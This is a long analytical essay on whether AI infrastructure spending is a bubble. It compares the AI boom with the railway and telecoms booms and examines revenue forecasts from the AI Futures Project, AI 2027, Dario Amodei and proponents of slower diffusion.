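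Agents are a more likely source of heavy demand. In the IEA's comparison, chips use about 0.05 watt-hours when a medium-sized model writes a short text, and about 50 watt-hours when an agent reasons through several steps. Ten billion of these agent tasks a day would use 183 TWh a year, more than all AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

Some of the electricity demand may also come from research. The IEA believes that using AI models now takes more electricity than training them, but Anthropic spends most of its compute budget on research. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because research also involves running models, but electricity used for research does not reflect customer demand.

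Growth in electricity demand can also understate growth in AI use. Google cut the energy used per Gemini text request by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, so it could have served 33 times as many requests with the same amount of electricity. The IEA notes that revenue at major model providers rose fivefold over a year in which electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by half. If electricity use at those data centres grew at about the same rate as the providers' own use, the providers' revenue per unit of electricity more than tripled.

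A fall in electricity use would be just as ambiguous, because it could come from more efficient chips or from customers leaving. Data on how heavily servers are used would help distinguish the two. If capacity kept rising while servers did less work, that would be evidence of overbuilding well before anyone defaulted on a loan. Companies that have published how much energy a single request uses have not said how they will divide their planned capacity between customers, agents and training.

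## What do earlier infrastructure booms teach?

Investors have overbuilt new infrastructure several times before. Analysts mostly compare AI spending with British railways in the 1840s, American railways before 1873 and the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s. All three booms ended in heavy losses for investors and left behind useful infrastructure, though the benefits took very different amounts of time to arrive.

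### British railways in the 1840s

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, puts the 1847 peak of British railway investment at £43.9 million, or 7.3% of GDP. Nearly all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Investors could join a project with a small deposit but had to pay much larger sums once construction started.

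Partly because of this delay, spending peaked two years after share prices, which began to fall in mid-1845. Parliament approved 4,538 miles of new line in 1846 but only 8 miles in 1850. Companies still invested £13.1 million in 1850, as much as in 1845, because a half-finished line would earn nothing. Heavy spending late in a boom can therefore reflect old commitments more than current confidence.

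Railway revenue rose every year through the crash. It doubled between 1845 and 1850, but capital invested in railways nearly tripled. The table is based on Odlyzko's figures, and its last column does not deduct running costs.

| Year | Miles open | Capital invested to date | Yearly revenue | Revenue as a share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,441 | £88.5 million | £6.1 million | 6.9% |
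| 1850 | 6,621 | £245.8 million | £12.7 million | 5.2% |
| 1855 | 8,280 | £297.6 million | £20.5 million | 6.9% |
| 1860 | 10,433 | £348.1 million | £26.4 million | 7.6% |

Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, reports that an index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Promoters had said new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a year, or 10% of the cost. The lines actually cost £30,000–40,000 a mile and brought in £1,000–1,500 a year, or 2.5–5%. Odlyzko argues that fraud hid these poor returns for a while but did not cause them.

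Investors also had a recent reason to ignore warnings. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes a wildly speculative railway mania in the 1830s that still made money for investors. Share prices collapsed then too, but a few years later the new lines were doing well and the sceptics seemed to have been wrong.

The British economy gained quickly because each railway line carried traffic as soon as it opened. Freight revenue rose from £2.2 million in 1845 to £14.2 million in 1860. Odlyzko thinks it is easy to argue that the mania benefited the economy as a whole, although people have debated since the 1850s how much of Britain's later growth the railways caused.

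### American railways up to 1873

American railway investment peaked at about 4% of GDP in 1872, according to Azhar's research firm, Exponential View (2025). Much of the money came from bonds, and by the early 1870s debt averaged 46% of railway companies' total assets. Governments also helped finance construction, as they did almost everywhere except Britain.

Railroad revenue grew by 22% shortly before the crash and fell by 3% after it. Much of the earlier growth probably came from new track. FRED's *Gross Earnings of Railroads for United States*, which is quarterly and seems to cover only a few lines, rose by less than 5% in 1871. Railroads owed interest on their bonds whether or not traffic grew, so even a 3% fall in revenue could make those payments harder to meet.

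Railway shares peaked in late 1872, and the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days in September 1873. BCA Research's *When Capex Booms Turn Into Busts* (2025) puts losses on corporate bonds between 1873 and 1875 at 36% of their face value.

Building continued after the crash. *Long Cycles* (Ulmer, 1954) describes American railway investment as coming in "towering waves". Companies laid the most track in 1887, just over 13,000 miles, and excess capacity then pushed transport prices down. By 1894 about a fifth of the network was in receivership, with court appointees running the insolvent companies.

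The United States gained a great deal from railways over the same decades. The economists Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg estimate that American GDP would have been 25% lower in 1890 without them (reported in ITIF, 2020). In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel had put the direct gain at less than 5%. Fogel mainly counted savings on transport, while Hornbeck and Rotemberg also count the growth of manufacturing in places that railways connected to larger markets. Even the lower figure is a large benefit from one industry, and it built up during decades of repeated financial crises.

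### Telecoms fibre from 1996 to 2001

The telecoms boom followed changes in technology and regulation. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. Exponential View estimates that telecoms investment peaked at about 1% of American GDP. Long-distance fibre was only part of this investment. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* puts total fibre spending at over $100 billion over roughly five years, equal to about 1% of a single year's GDP.

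The builders relied on a forecast that was far too high. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but Odlyzko, then at Bell Labs, found that it doubled every year for most of the 1990s. Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by about 158 in two years, compared with 4 for doubling every year. After two years, a company that built for the faster rate would have had about 40 times the capacity it needed.

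Much of the money was borrowed. Thompson (2025), in *Why AI Is Not a Bubble*, quotes Azhar's account of how the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent new network operators billions to buy their equipment. Lucent and Nortel booked these circularly financed sales as revenue at once, although the operators did not yet have enough paying customers. When the operators defaulted, Lucent and Nortel lost the money they had lent.

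Telecoms revenue grew by 16% a year before the crash and fell by 0.5% afterwards, according to Exponential View. The share price of Level 3, which had been spending about $110 million a week on its network, fell by 95%. Noam (2006) says that telecoms shares worldwide lost $4 trillion in value and that the industry's investment halved.

Much of the fibre stayed unused for more than a decade, until video streaming helped fill it in the early 2010s. Internet users eventually benefited from the spare capacity, but too late to help most of the people who had paid for it.

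### Does a crash have to come first?

The economist Carlota Perez built a general theory from cases like these in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). In what Perez calls the installation phase, investors put far more money into new infrastructure than its early revenue can justify. In the deployment phase, the technology spreads through the economy and raises productivity. A financial crash often comes between the two.

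A crash can help a technology spread by making its infrastructure cheap. Suppose a data centre costs $100 to build and its owner goes bankrupt. A buyer who pays $30 for it needs only 30% as much revenue, after running costs, to earn the same rate of return. The buyer can therefore charge customers much less, while the original investors lose the other $70.

History fits the theory only loosely. Odlyzko objects that Perez leaves out the British mania of the 1830s, which ended well for investors. American railways went through several crashes and kept expanding between them, so no single crash divides installation from deployment. Electricity also fits poorly. BCA Research reports that the share of American households with access to it rose from 8% in 1907 to 35% in 1920 and 68% in 1930, so most of this increase came before the crash of 1929.

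The theory is also based on technologies that succeeded, so while it explains how AI could transform the economy after a crash, it cannot show that AI will do so.

### AI beside the earlier booms

| | British railways | American railways | Telecoms | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment at its peak, as a share of GDP | 7.3% (1847) | about 4% (1872) | about 1% | about 1.3–1.6% of American GDP so far (2026) |
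| Main sources of money | Individual shareholders | Bonds and shares | Debt, shares and suppliers' loans | Technology companies' profits, and increasingly debt |
| Revenue growth | 16% a year, 1845–50 | 22%, then −3% | 16%, then −0.5% | about 35% a quarter in early 2026, probably slower since |
| Investors' losses | Shares fell 64% | 36% of corporate bonds' face value | $4 trillion of share value worldwide | Not yet known |
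| Gains to the economy | Soon after each line opened | Large by 1890 | After a decade or more | Not yet clear in productivity statistics |

The AI share of GDP is a rough estimate. The four largest hyperscalers plan about $730 billion of capex for 2026. If 70% of that goes to the United States, the share that Exponential View uses, it equals 1.6% of American GDP, which is about $32 trillion. Counting only the capex above its 2023 level gives 1.3%. AI spending has therefore passed the telecoms boom relative to the economy but is still far below the railway booms. In September 2025 Exponential View expected AI spending to reach $800 billion a year worldwide in 2030, which now looks much too slow.

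### Checking the ratios of investment to revenue

Commentators often use Azhar's ratio of investment to revenue to compare the booms. The usual figures are about two for American railways, four for telecoms and six for AI in 2025. All three come from Exponential View, and Thompson lists them among the main arguments that AI is a bubble.

For AI, Exponential View divided a forecast of $370 billion in data-centre capex in 2025 by a forecast of $60 billion in generative AI revenue, giving a ratio of 6.2. The spending figure covers data centres worldwide, including computing unrelated to AI. The revenue figure excludes indirect income, such as what Meta earns when AI makes its adverts more effective. Using Morgan Stanley's broader estimate of $153 billion in AI revenue for 2025 would lower the ratio to 2.4.

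Telecoms investment could not have been four times revenue across the whole industry. If investment was about 1% of GDP, that ratio would put revenue at only 0.25% of GDP. But *A Failure to Communicate* (Pociask, 2004) puts the output of American telecoms services at 2.2% of GDP in 2003, which would make investment about half of revenue. The ratio of four must therefore refer to a narrower group, such as the newer networks.

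The railway figures have the same problem. British railways had a ratio of about 5 in 1847, or nearer 4 using the higher revenue per mile in Odlyzko's 2012 paper, but both figures include revenue from lines that were running well before the boom. Counting only the revenue added since 1844 would raise the ratio from 5 to 13. That is closer to the method used for AI, which leaves out the cloud companies' older business.

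The ranking of the booms therefore depends largely on which revenue is counted, and it is weak evidence that AI is three times as overbuilt as American railways were. Tracking one ratio over time is more useful, provided the method stays the same. But Nolan (2025), in *AI isn't a bubble*, reports that Azhar switched in autumn 2025 from forecasts to actual figures for the previous twelve months, which helped push this gauge into its danger zone.

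Early in 2026, Azhar expected the ratio of capex to revenue to fall below 3 by the second quarter (*Why $650 billion in AI investment is not a bubble*). It probably did not, since the hyperscalers' planned capex for 2026 was still about 4.2 times June's annualised end-user revenue.

### Which way the differences cut

Chips go out of date much faster than track or fibre. If a railway invests four times its yearly revenue in track that lasts forty years, its yearly depreciation equals 10% of revenue. If an AI company invests the same multiple, with 60% going on equipment that lasts five years and 40% on buildings that last twenty, its yearly depreciation equals 56% of revenue. Exponential View estimates that only about a third of hyperscaler capex goes on short-lived chips, which would lower this to 40%. Either way, a given ratio of investment to revenue is riskier for AI investors than it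 was for railway investors.

The short life of chips also reduces what a crash would leave behind. Fibre was still useful when video streaming became popular ten years later, but chips from 2026 will be of little use in 2036. The buildings, cooling and power connections would last longer, so a crash could still leave future AI companies with cheap sites.

Short-lived chips limit how long a glut can last. If companies stopped buying chips, much of the spare capacity would be out of date within about five years, and prices could recover. Exponential View adds that failing companies might have to face their losses sooner than railways did. Some railways survived for years on weak business models because their track wore out slowly.

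The second difference is that profitable companies are paying for much of the AI boom. IEEE ComSoc notes that they produce far more cash than the fibre builders did. A company without large debts can survive a bad investment, which makes a chain of bankruptcies less likely. It can also keep building for longer after returns become poor, because it does not need a lender's approval. Shareholders can still lose heavily, as they did on British railways, which were funded mostly by shares. The protection that cash provides is also shrinking, since three of the four largest hyperscalers spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter of 2026. GSMA Intelligence's *Are we seeing another dot-com moment?* warns that a correction would now come with more debt in the system.

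AI capacity also seems to be in use as soon as it opens, whereas much of the fibre sat unused for more than a decade. Amazon's Andy Jassy said in 2025 that customers were consuming new capacity as fast as the company could add it. This is good evidence that AI companies are not overestimating demand as the fibre builders did. It is weaker evidence that the demand is profitable, because developers use much of their computing for research and pay for some of it with investors' money. Britain's new railways also carried plenty of passengers and freight, but at prices too low to repay the cost of the lines.

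### Wang and Chen's test for a bubble

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, May 2026) proposes a way to test for a bubble in each layer of the AI industry. Wang and Chen did not run the tests, so their conclusions are judgements based on other people's evidence.

Their first measure compares an asset's price with an estimate of what its future earnings are worth today:

residual exuberance = log(price) − log(estimated value)

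If a share costs $150 and an analyst values its future earnings at $100, the residual is log(1.5), or about 0.41. If the analyst expects faster growth and values the earnings at $150, the residual is zero. A high residual can therefore mean that the price is too high or the analyst is too cautious. Wang and Chen recommend calculating the residual under several forecasts, from slow adoption to rapid productivity growth.

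Another test looks for explosive prices. In simplified form, it estimates:

change in price = a + b × previous price

If b is reliably above zero, a higher price tends to be followed by a larger rise. The full versions repeat the test over many periods to find when an explosive episode began. But a company's earnings can be explosive too. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth went from 47% to 132% and then 144%, so the test could flag a share price that merely kept pace with the company's sales.

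Wang and Chen would add measures of hype, share sales and whether data centres can repay their cost, and then see whether the combined signals predict large falls in price. Their judgements by layer are as follows:

| Layer | Support for current prices | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large sales and high profit margins | Customers order too much during a shortage |
| Cloud companies | Established customers and strong finances | They build to keep up with rivals and earn low returns |
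| Data centres and power | Scarce sites and electricity | Loans outlast the equipment's useful life |
| Model developers | Rapid adoption | High computing costs and cheaper rivals |
| Applications | Tools that automate particular jobs | Customers can easily switch |

They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the most danger in privately owned developers with opaque finances, applications that rivals can easily copy, and data centres that need very heavy use to pay off. They think leading suppliers with large sales look safer but may still be overpriced.

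This is a sensible list of where to look, but the claim that some parts of an industry are in a bubble is hard to prove wrong. Almost any mixture of successes and failures would fit it, and the paper does not say how large those parts are. Some of the paper's evidence is also already out of date, because Anthropic has since published its accounts and sold shares to the public, so investors can now check much of what was private in May.

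### Booms and crashes as evidence

A crash would be only weak evidence against rapid transformation, because crashes have also happened to technologies that changed the economy. Suppose the chance of an AI crash is 60% if AI will transform the economy and 80% if it will not. Someone who begins with even odds should then lower the chance of transformation after a crash from 50% to about 43%:

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 0.43

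The 60% and 80% are invented, but the result would be small for any two similar numbers.

Share prices can even fall because a technology is succeeding. Wang and Chen describe a model by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi in which investors are unsure how productive a new technology is. While few companies use it, a failure would hurt only those companies. Once the whole economy depends on it, investors cannot avoid the risk by owning other shares, so they demand a higher return and pay less for the same expected earnings.

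An infrastructure boom shows that investors expected large profits, but it does not establish economic transformation. British railway investors expected them too, from lines that earned 2.5–5% of their cost before expenses. The usual list of historical booms leaves out those in technologies that proved unimportant, so it cannot show how often the technology behind a boom turns out to be important.

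Past booms are no better a guide to when a boom will end. In November 2025, BCA Research concluded from them that the AI boom would end within six to twelve months. A year later, share prices had become shaky, but the hyperscalers were spending more than ever and planning further increases for 2027.

If a crash comes, what customers do afterwards will be more informative than the fall in share prices. British railway investment fell by almost half in 1850, but railway revenue rose by 11% as people kept finding new uses for the lines.

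## What revenue do forecasters of rapid transformation expect?

Some people who expect AI to transform the economy within years have published revenue forecasts detailed enough to compare with actual sales. The most explicit come from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*. In August 2026 the group added revenue to the model it uses to forecast when AI will take over programming.

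### From a capability score to revenue

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Because this definition concerns only the leading company, an Automated Coder could exist before other firms had automated any of their own programming.

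They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They put the index at 161 in August 2026, growing by 15 points a year. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

So far, the leading developer's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points. With Anthropic's July run rate of $65 billion as the starting point, the relation is:

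revenue = $65 billion × 10^((ECI − 161) ÷ 15)

If revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points the index gains, a five-point gain multiplies revenue by about 2.15. Revenue would then grow from about $65 billion at a score of 161 to about $140 billion at 166 and $650 billion at 176. If the index keeps rising by 15 points a year, revenue would rise tenfold every year, as Anthropic's did in 2024 and 2025.

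Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead think growth will slow soon, so they use a median current rate of five to seven times a year. The rate reflects their judgement about everything the formula leaves out, and it has the same effect as assuming that a tenfold rise in revenue now takes 18–21 points of progress instead of 15.

They also have to guess how much the leading developer will be earning when an Automated Coder arrives. A comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an earlier post in the series, suggests watching for the point when AI coding revenue is about to overtake the combined income of all software engineers. If the world has 25 million engineers who earn $40,000 on average (round numbers, for illustration), that is $1 trillion a year. Revenue would have to rise 15.4-fold from July's level, and at sixfold growth a year this takes:

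log(15.4) ÷ log(6) ≈ 1.5 years

The date is therefore early 2028. A guess of $10 trillion would delay it by only 1.3 years, so the range of dates is fairly narrow even though the revenue guess is very uncertain. The growth rate matters much more. If revenue only tripled each year, it would reach $1 trillion in early 2029 and $10 trillion in early 2031.

Engineers' income may also be the wrong benchmark. If competition makes automated coding far cheaper than the engineers it replaces, an Automated Coder could arrive while AI revenue is still well below what engineers earn.

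### How much weight the method gets

The August forecast uses three methods, one of which is based on revenue. The AI Futures Project gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An engineer who now does two days' work in one has an uplift of 2. The simplest version of this method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

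The third method uses time horizons, meaning the length of the coding tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes estimates of them. Time horizons measure coding ability more directly than revenue does, but nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

The group states several weaknesses of the revenue method. A developer's sales also depend on how much of its compute it uses to serve customers and on the profit margin it earns from them. Even if both stayed constant, revenue might not keep rising exponentially with capability.

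All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he takes as some reason for confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because he chose the inputs to all of them, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed its views. The three forecasters still disagree by more than two years, with median dates for an Automated Coder of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. For all of these dates, the forecasters assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

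Revenue has since grown more slowly than the August model assumed. At the assumed growth of five to seven times a year, Anthropic's run rate would have risen from $65 billion at the end of July to $97–106 billion at the end of October. Sacra estimated about $80 billion for October, which implies growth of roughly 2.3 times a year. Three months of data and one outside estimate can't establish whether the model is wrong overall, but its assumed rate was clearly too high for the autumn.

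The group's previous extrapolation, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), had the opposite problem. It started from about $20 billion in revenue for the frontier developers combined and assumed growth of 4.1 times a year, reaching $100 trillion, most of today's world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters conceded that there was "something silly about this", since every earlier technology sector eventually levelled off, but thought AI might be an exception because in principle it can do everything. The same extrapolation gives about $51 billion for August 2026, less than half of what OpenAI and Anthropic were making.

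Such a long extrapolation is somewhat circular. AI could earn $100 trillion only if it did most of the world's work, so anyone who doubts that it will be able to do so by 2031 has the same reason to doubt the revenue. But the growth so far is still evidence, because revenue could have levelled off at $30 billion and did not.

### The revenue path in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which OpenBrain, a fictional leading AI developer, reaches a revenue run rate of $100 billion in mid-2027. OpenAI, the real leader when the scenario was written, had a run rate of about $6 billion at the end of 2024. To reach $100 billion by mid-2027, its run rate would have to slightly more than triple each year. At that steady pace, it would pass $18 billion at the end of 2025 and $36 billion in July 2026.

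OpenAI ended 2025 at $21.4 billion, and Anthropic had overtaken it by July 2026, reaching $65 billion. The leading real company was therefore well ahead of this path, even allowing for Anthropic's gross accounting. Anthropic needs to grow only 25% from October's estimated $80 billion to match OpenBrain's mid-2027 revenue.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each quantitative prediction a pace, with 100% meaning that reality was moving exactly as fast as the scenario, and put the total at about 65%. The result depends on how they average, since the mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%. They raised the total to about 75% in July, after more data came in, and the August update gives a range of 70–90%. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75%, or in early 2028 at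 60%.

Revenue scored 80% in February, but the speed-up of AI research scored only 17%. That score is low partly because the graders revised their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began. The gap still matters a great deal, because AI research done by AI drives the transformation in *AI 2027*. Revenue kept up with the scenario, and later overtook it, without most of the predicted research speed-up. The match is therefore good evidence for the scenario's account of demand for AI, but weak evidence for the rest of it.

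Arrival after 2027 would not refute the forecast either. The forecasters chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely year at the time, but their median dates were somewhat later.

### Amodei's trillions

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AI revenue to reach trillions of dollars a year before 2030. He expects this revenue to come from what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners and can do any job a person does at a computer. He gave a 90% chance of such systems within ten years and roughly even odds of them within one to three. He was less sure how soon the revenue would follow. He said it might take one or two years, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long.

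In his slower variant, the geniuses arrive in 2028, when the industry's revenue is in the low hundreds of billions of dollars, and customers take two more years to bring it into the trillions. In June 2026, end-user revenue was running at $175 billion a year, already close to this variant's level for 2028.

To reach $2 trillion a year by the end of 2029, end-user revenue would have to double every year from June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate was still growing two- to threefold a year in late autumn. Amodei's forecast of trillions of dollars in revenue could therefore come true without growth speeding up again, but growth would have to stop slowing, which would be hard for an industry that is already this large.

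Amodei has an interest in high forecasts, since Anthropic sold shares to the public nine months later. He bought compute more cautiously than he forecast, and his purchases may be a better guide to what he believes. Patel asked why a company that expected genius-level AI within a few years was not buying every chip it could. Amodei answered that if Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year from $10 billion at the beginning of 2026, it would reach $100 billion at the end of the year and $1 trillion at the end of 2027, but Anthropic would have to order the compute for that revenue a year or two in advance. If it ordered $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would take in $250 billion, a quarter of its bill. He said that even $800 billion of revenue would bankrupt it.

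Amodei could be this cautious and have great confidence in the technology, because being right a year late would still destroy the company. But his caution shows that he would not risk Anthropic on the tenfold curve.

### The paths by year

The table compares these paths. The first three columns of figures cover a single developer, the next covers the frontier developers together, and the last covers the whole industry. Figures are annual rates at the end of each year. All except OpenBrain's $100 billion and Amodei's own figures are extrapolated from the stated growth rates.

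| End of year | August 2026 model, at 5–7 times a year | OpenBrain in *AI 2027* | Anthropic at tenfold growth | Frontier developers at 4.1 times a year | Amodei's slower variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $127–146 billion | about $57 billion | $100 billion | $82 billion | – |
| 2027 | $0.6–1.0 trillion | above $100 billion | $1 trillion | $340 billion | – |
| 2028 | $3–7 trillion | – | – | $1.4 trillion | low hundreds of billions |
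| 2029 | – | – | – | $5.7 trillion | – |
| 2030 | – | – | – | $23 trillion | trillions |

The highest revenue forecast for the end of 2028 is more than ten times the lowest, although every forecaster in the table expects AI to transform the economy quickly. Most of the difference comes from their assumptions about how long sales will lag behind AI capability.

### Why revenue could lag behind capability

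Developers have to order compute before they know how much customers will want, and Amodei gave a simplified example of the consequences. A developer pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The other half goes to research, and the developer makes a $50 billion profit.

Suppose the developer instead uses only $30 billion of its compute to serve customers. At the same prices, it takes in $90 billion and loses $10 billion, but its research compute rises from $50 billion to $70 billion. Revenue is 40% lower, but the next model will probably be better. The cause could be disappointing demand or the developer's choice to keep more compute for research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain temporarily keeps one of its strongest models for its own research instead of selling it.

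Developers can't take this to the extreme. Amodei pointed out that a company with no revenue could not raise money or sign compute deals for the following year. He also thinks research has diminishing returns, so the extra $20 billion in the example buys much less progress per dollar than the first $50 billion.

Buyers can cause a delay too. Amodei said that when a large company wants Anthropic's coding agent, its lawyers and security staff have to approve the tool, executives who are far from the technology have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, and managers then have to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Start-ups adopt the same product many months earlier. He still thought large companies were moving much faster than they usually do with new technology.

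Patel called diffusion an excuse people make when a model can't do the job. A new AI system can read a company's files in minutes, and every copy is as good as the one the company tested. Hiring a person is slower and riskier, yet employers pay around $50 trillion a year in wages. Patel argued that if AI could replace an employee, companies would find AI easier to take on than a new recruit.

This argument works well for AI that can do a whole job, but less well for today's tools, which do parts of many jobs and so require firms to rearrange work around them. Amodei agreed that the geniuses had not yet arrived, and said everyone in the room would know if they had. Both men can therefore accept that revenue is limited today in large part because AI still lacks some abilities. They disagree about how long the remaining delay will be once AI has them.

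You and Bye instead ask how much revenue would still grow if the models stopped improving. They think sales would keep rising for a while as more people adopted the existing models. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $300 billion a year by August 2027 and progress then stopped, they would still expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually. A trillion dollars of revenue in the 2030s could thus come from models not much better than those of 2027. The same revenue in 2028 would be much harder to explain without large improvements, because firms would have had little time to adapt.

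### Signs to look for before the revenue arrives

If revenue lags by years, a forecast of very powerful AI in early 2027 needs some other test. Ryan Greenblatt examined such a forecast by Anthropic in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He gave the company some credit for making a prediction but wished it had been more precise and included intermediate steps. He therefore worked out what would have to happen before 2027. AI would need to handle much longer engineering tasks during 2026, take over most of the engineering at AI companies, and noticeably speed up their research, all before it could match Nobel Prize winners across many fields. Greenblatt thought this unlikely to happen in time.

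He has since come to expect faster progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he writes that he had expected AI's time horizon on large programming tasks with easily checked results to be about 4 times as long as on METR's standard tasks. He now puts it at around 20 times, and considers more than 100 times plausible. On randomly selected work inside AI companies, however, the time horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. By these figures, AI can handle tasks 40–60 times as long when they are easy to check as when they are ordinary work at an AI company.

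That gap is a reason for caution about extrapolating the revenue trend. AI developers earn much of their revenue from programming, where users can often check the AI's work by running tests, but a law firm can't test a contract that way. The next tenfold rise in revenue may therefore require more than another 15-point gain on an index.

One of the signs Greenblatt was looking for may have appeared in autumn 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this at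 under 4%.

They now expect AI that can replace every human AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They also see a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. They base the new forecast on measures of research, such as how well AI chooses experiments and how much of Anthropic's work it does, and do not list revenue among their methods.

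The forecasters moved their timeline earlier in the same months that AI developers' revenue growth slowed. The two can be consistent if the gains from faster research have so far stayed inside the laboratories. But METR's estimate has a wide range, and the new forecast depends on it more than on any other single source. The economic effect of faster research remains a prediction until it leads to products that customers buy.

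### How revenue pays for better models

Revenue is a measure of AI capability, but it also increases capability by paying for the compute used to make better models, which then bring in more revenue. Whether this loop continues depends on how much extra revenue a developer gets from extra compute.

Suppose a developer always spends the same share of its revenue on compute, so that its compute grows as fast as its revenue did the year before. Let *e* be the percentage by which revenue rises when compute rises by 1%. For small changes this is a simple ratio, and for large ones it becomes a power:

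next year's growth factor = (this year's growth factor)^*e*

If *e* is 1, a developer that triples its revenue this year will triple it every following year. If *e* is 0.5, threefold growth this year falls to 1.7-fold the next year and 1.3-fold the year after, and growth soon nearly stops. If *e* is 1.2, threefold growth rises to 3.7-fold and then 4.9-fold.

Revenue has recently grown faster than compute, which might mean that *e* is above 1, but this isn't enough to show whether the loop would sustain itself. Amodei estimated that the industry's compute roughly triples each year, while OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate grew 4.7-fold in 2025. Several other things also raised revenue in that period, including better training methods and new products. A developer can also earn more by moving compute from research to customers, but only up to a point. Raising the customers' share from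 25% to 75% triples revenue, but a 75% share cannot triple again.

The loop is also slow, because a data centre takes a year or two to build even when lenders supply the money in advance. AI that improves its own software would not have to wait for construction. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the majority of progress comes from software rather than additional compute.

Better software may be enough for rapid progress in the laboratory, but trillions of dollars in sales would still require many chips. Amodei expected the industry to build 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and to roughly triple that amount each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At full load, 300 gigawatts would use about 2,600 terawatt-hours a year, nearly three times what the IEA expects data centres worldwide to use in 2030.

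Revenue of $2 trillion would require less than that. Amodei put the cost of compute at $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, and in his simplified example each dollar spent on serving customers brings in three. At those rates, $2 trillion of revenue would require 44–67 gigawatts. The IEA's forecast for AI-focused data centres in 2030 amounts to an average of 53 gigawatts, so developers would have to use nearly all of it for customers, leaving almost nothing for research. Either the IEA's forecast is too low, developers will have to earn much more from each gigawatt, or revenue will reach the trillions later than Amodei expects.

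## What do the slower views expect, and can revenue tell the views apart?

Narayanan and Kapoor have not published a revenue forecast, so readers have to infer what their view implies for revenue. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes decades of gradual change as the median outcome but gives no probabilities. When the *AI 2027* forecasters asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that they declined to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. Their later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) repeats their argument about slow diffusion and supports it with figures on jobs and growth, not sales.

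### A large AI industry with slow effects

One way to make the inference is to start from wages:

business revenue = world wages × share of working hours that involve AI × AI's price as a share of those wages

World wages are roughly $50 trillion a year, the figure Patel used. According to Narayanan's 2025 slides, Americans used AI for 0.5–3.5% of their working hours, although 40% of adults had used it. If AI were used for 3.5% of working hours worldwide, and employers paid 10% as much for it as for the labour in those hours, revenue would be $175 billion. This matches end-user revenue in June 2026 only by coincidence, because the 10% is invented and the estimate of hours predates the boom in coding agents.

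If AI spreads slowly and reaches 20% of working hours in 2036, revenue at the same price would be $1 trillion a year, having grown by only 19% a year. Slow diffusion is compatible with an AI industry almost six times its mid-2026 size.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which allows for even larger revenue. The world uses about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which costs $3 trillion at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If AI developers earned that much in 2045, AI could still be a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

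The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830. Industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much, however fast they grew. AI's share of the economy is also tiny, so AI sales can grow rapidly for a while even as the economy grows at its usual rate.

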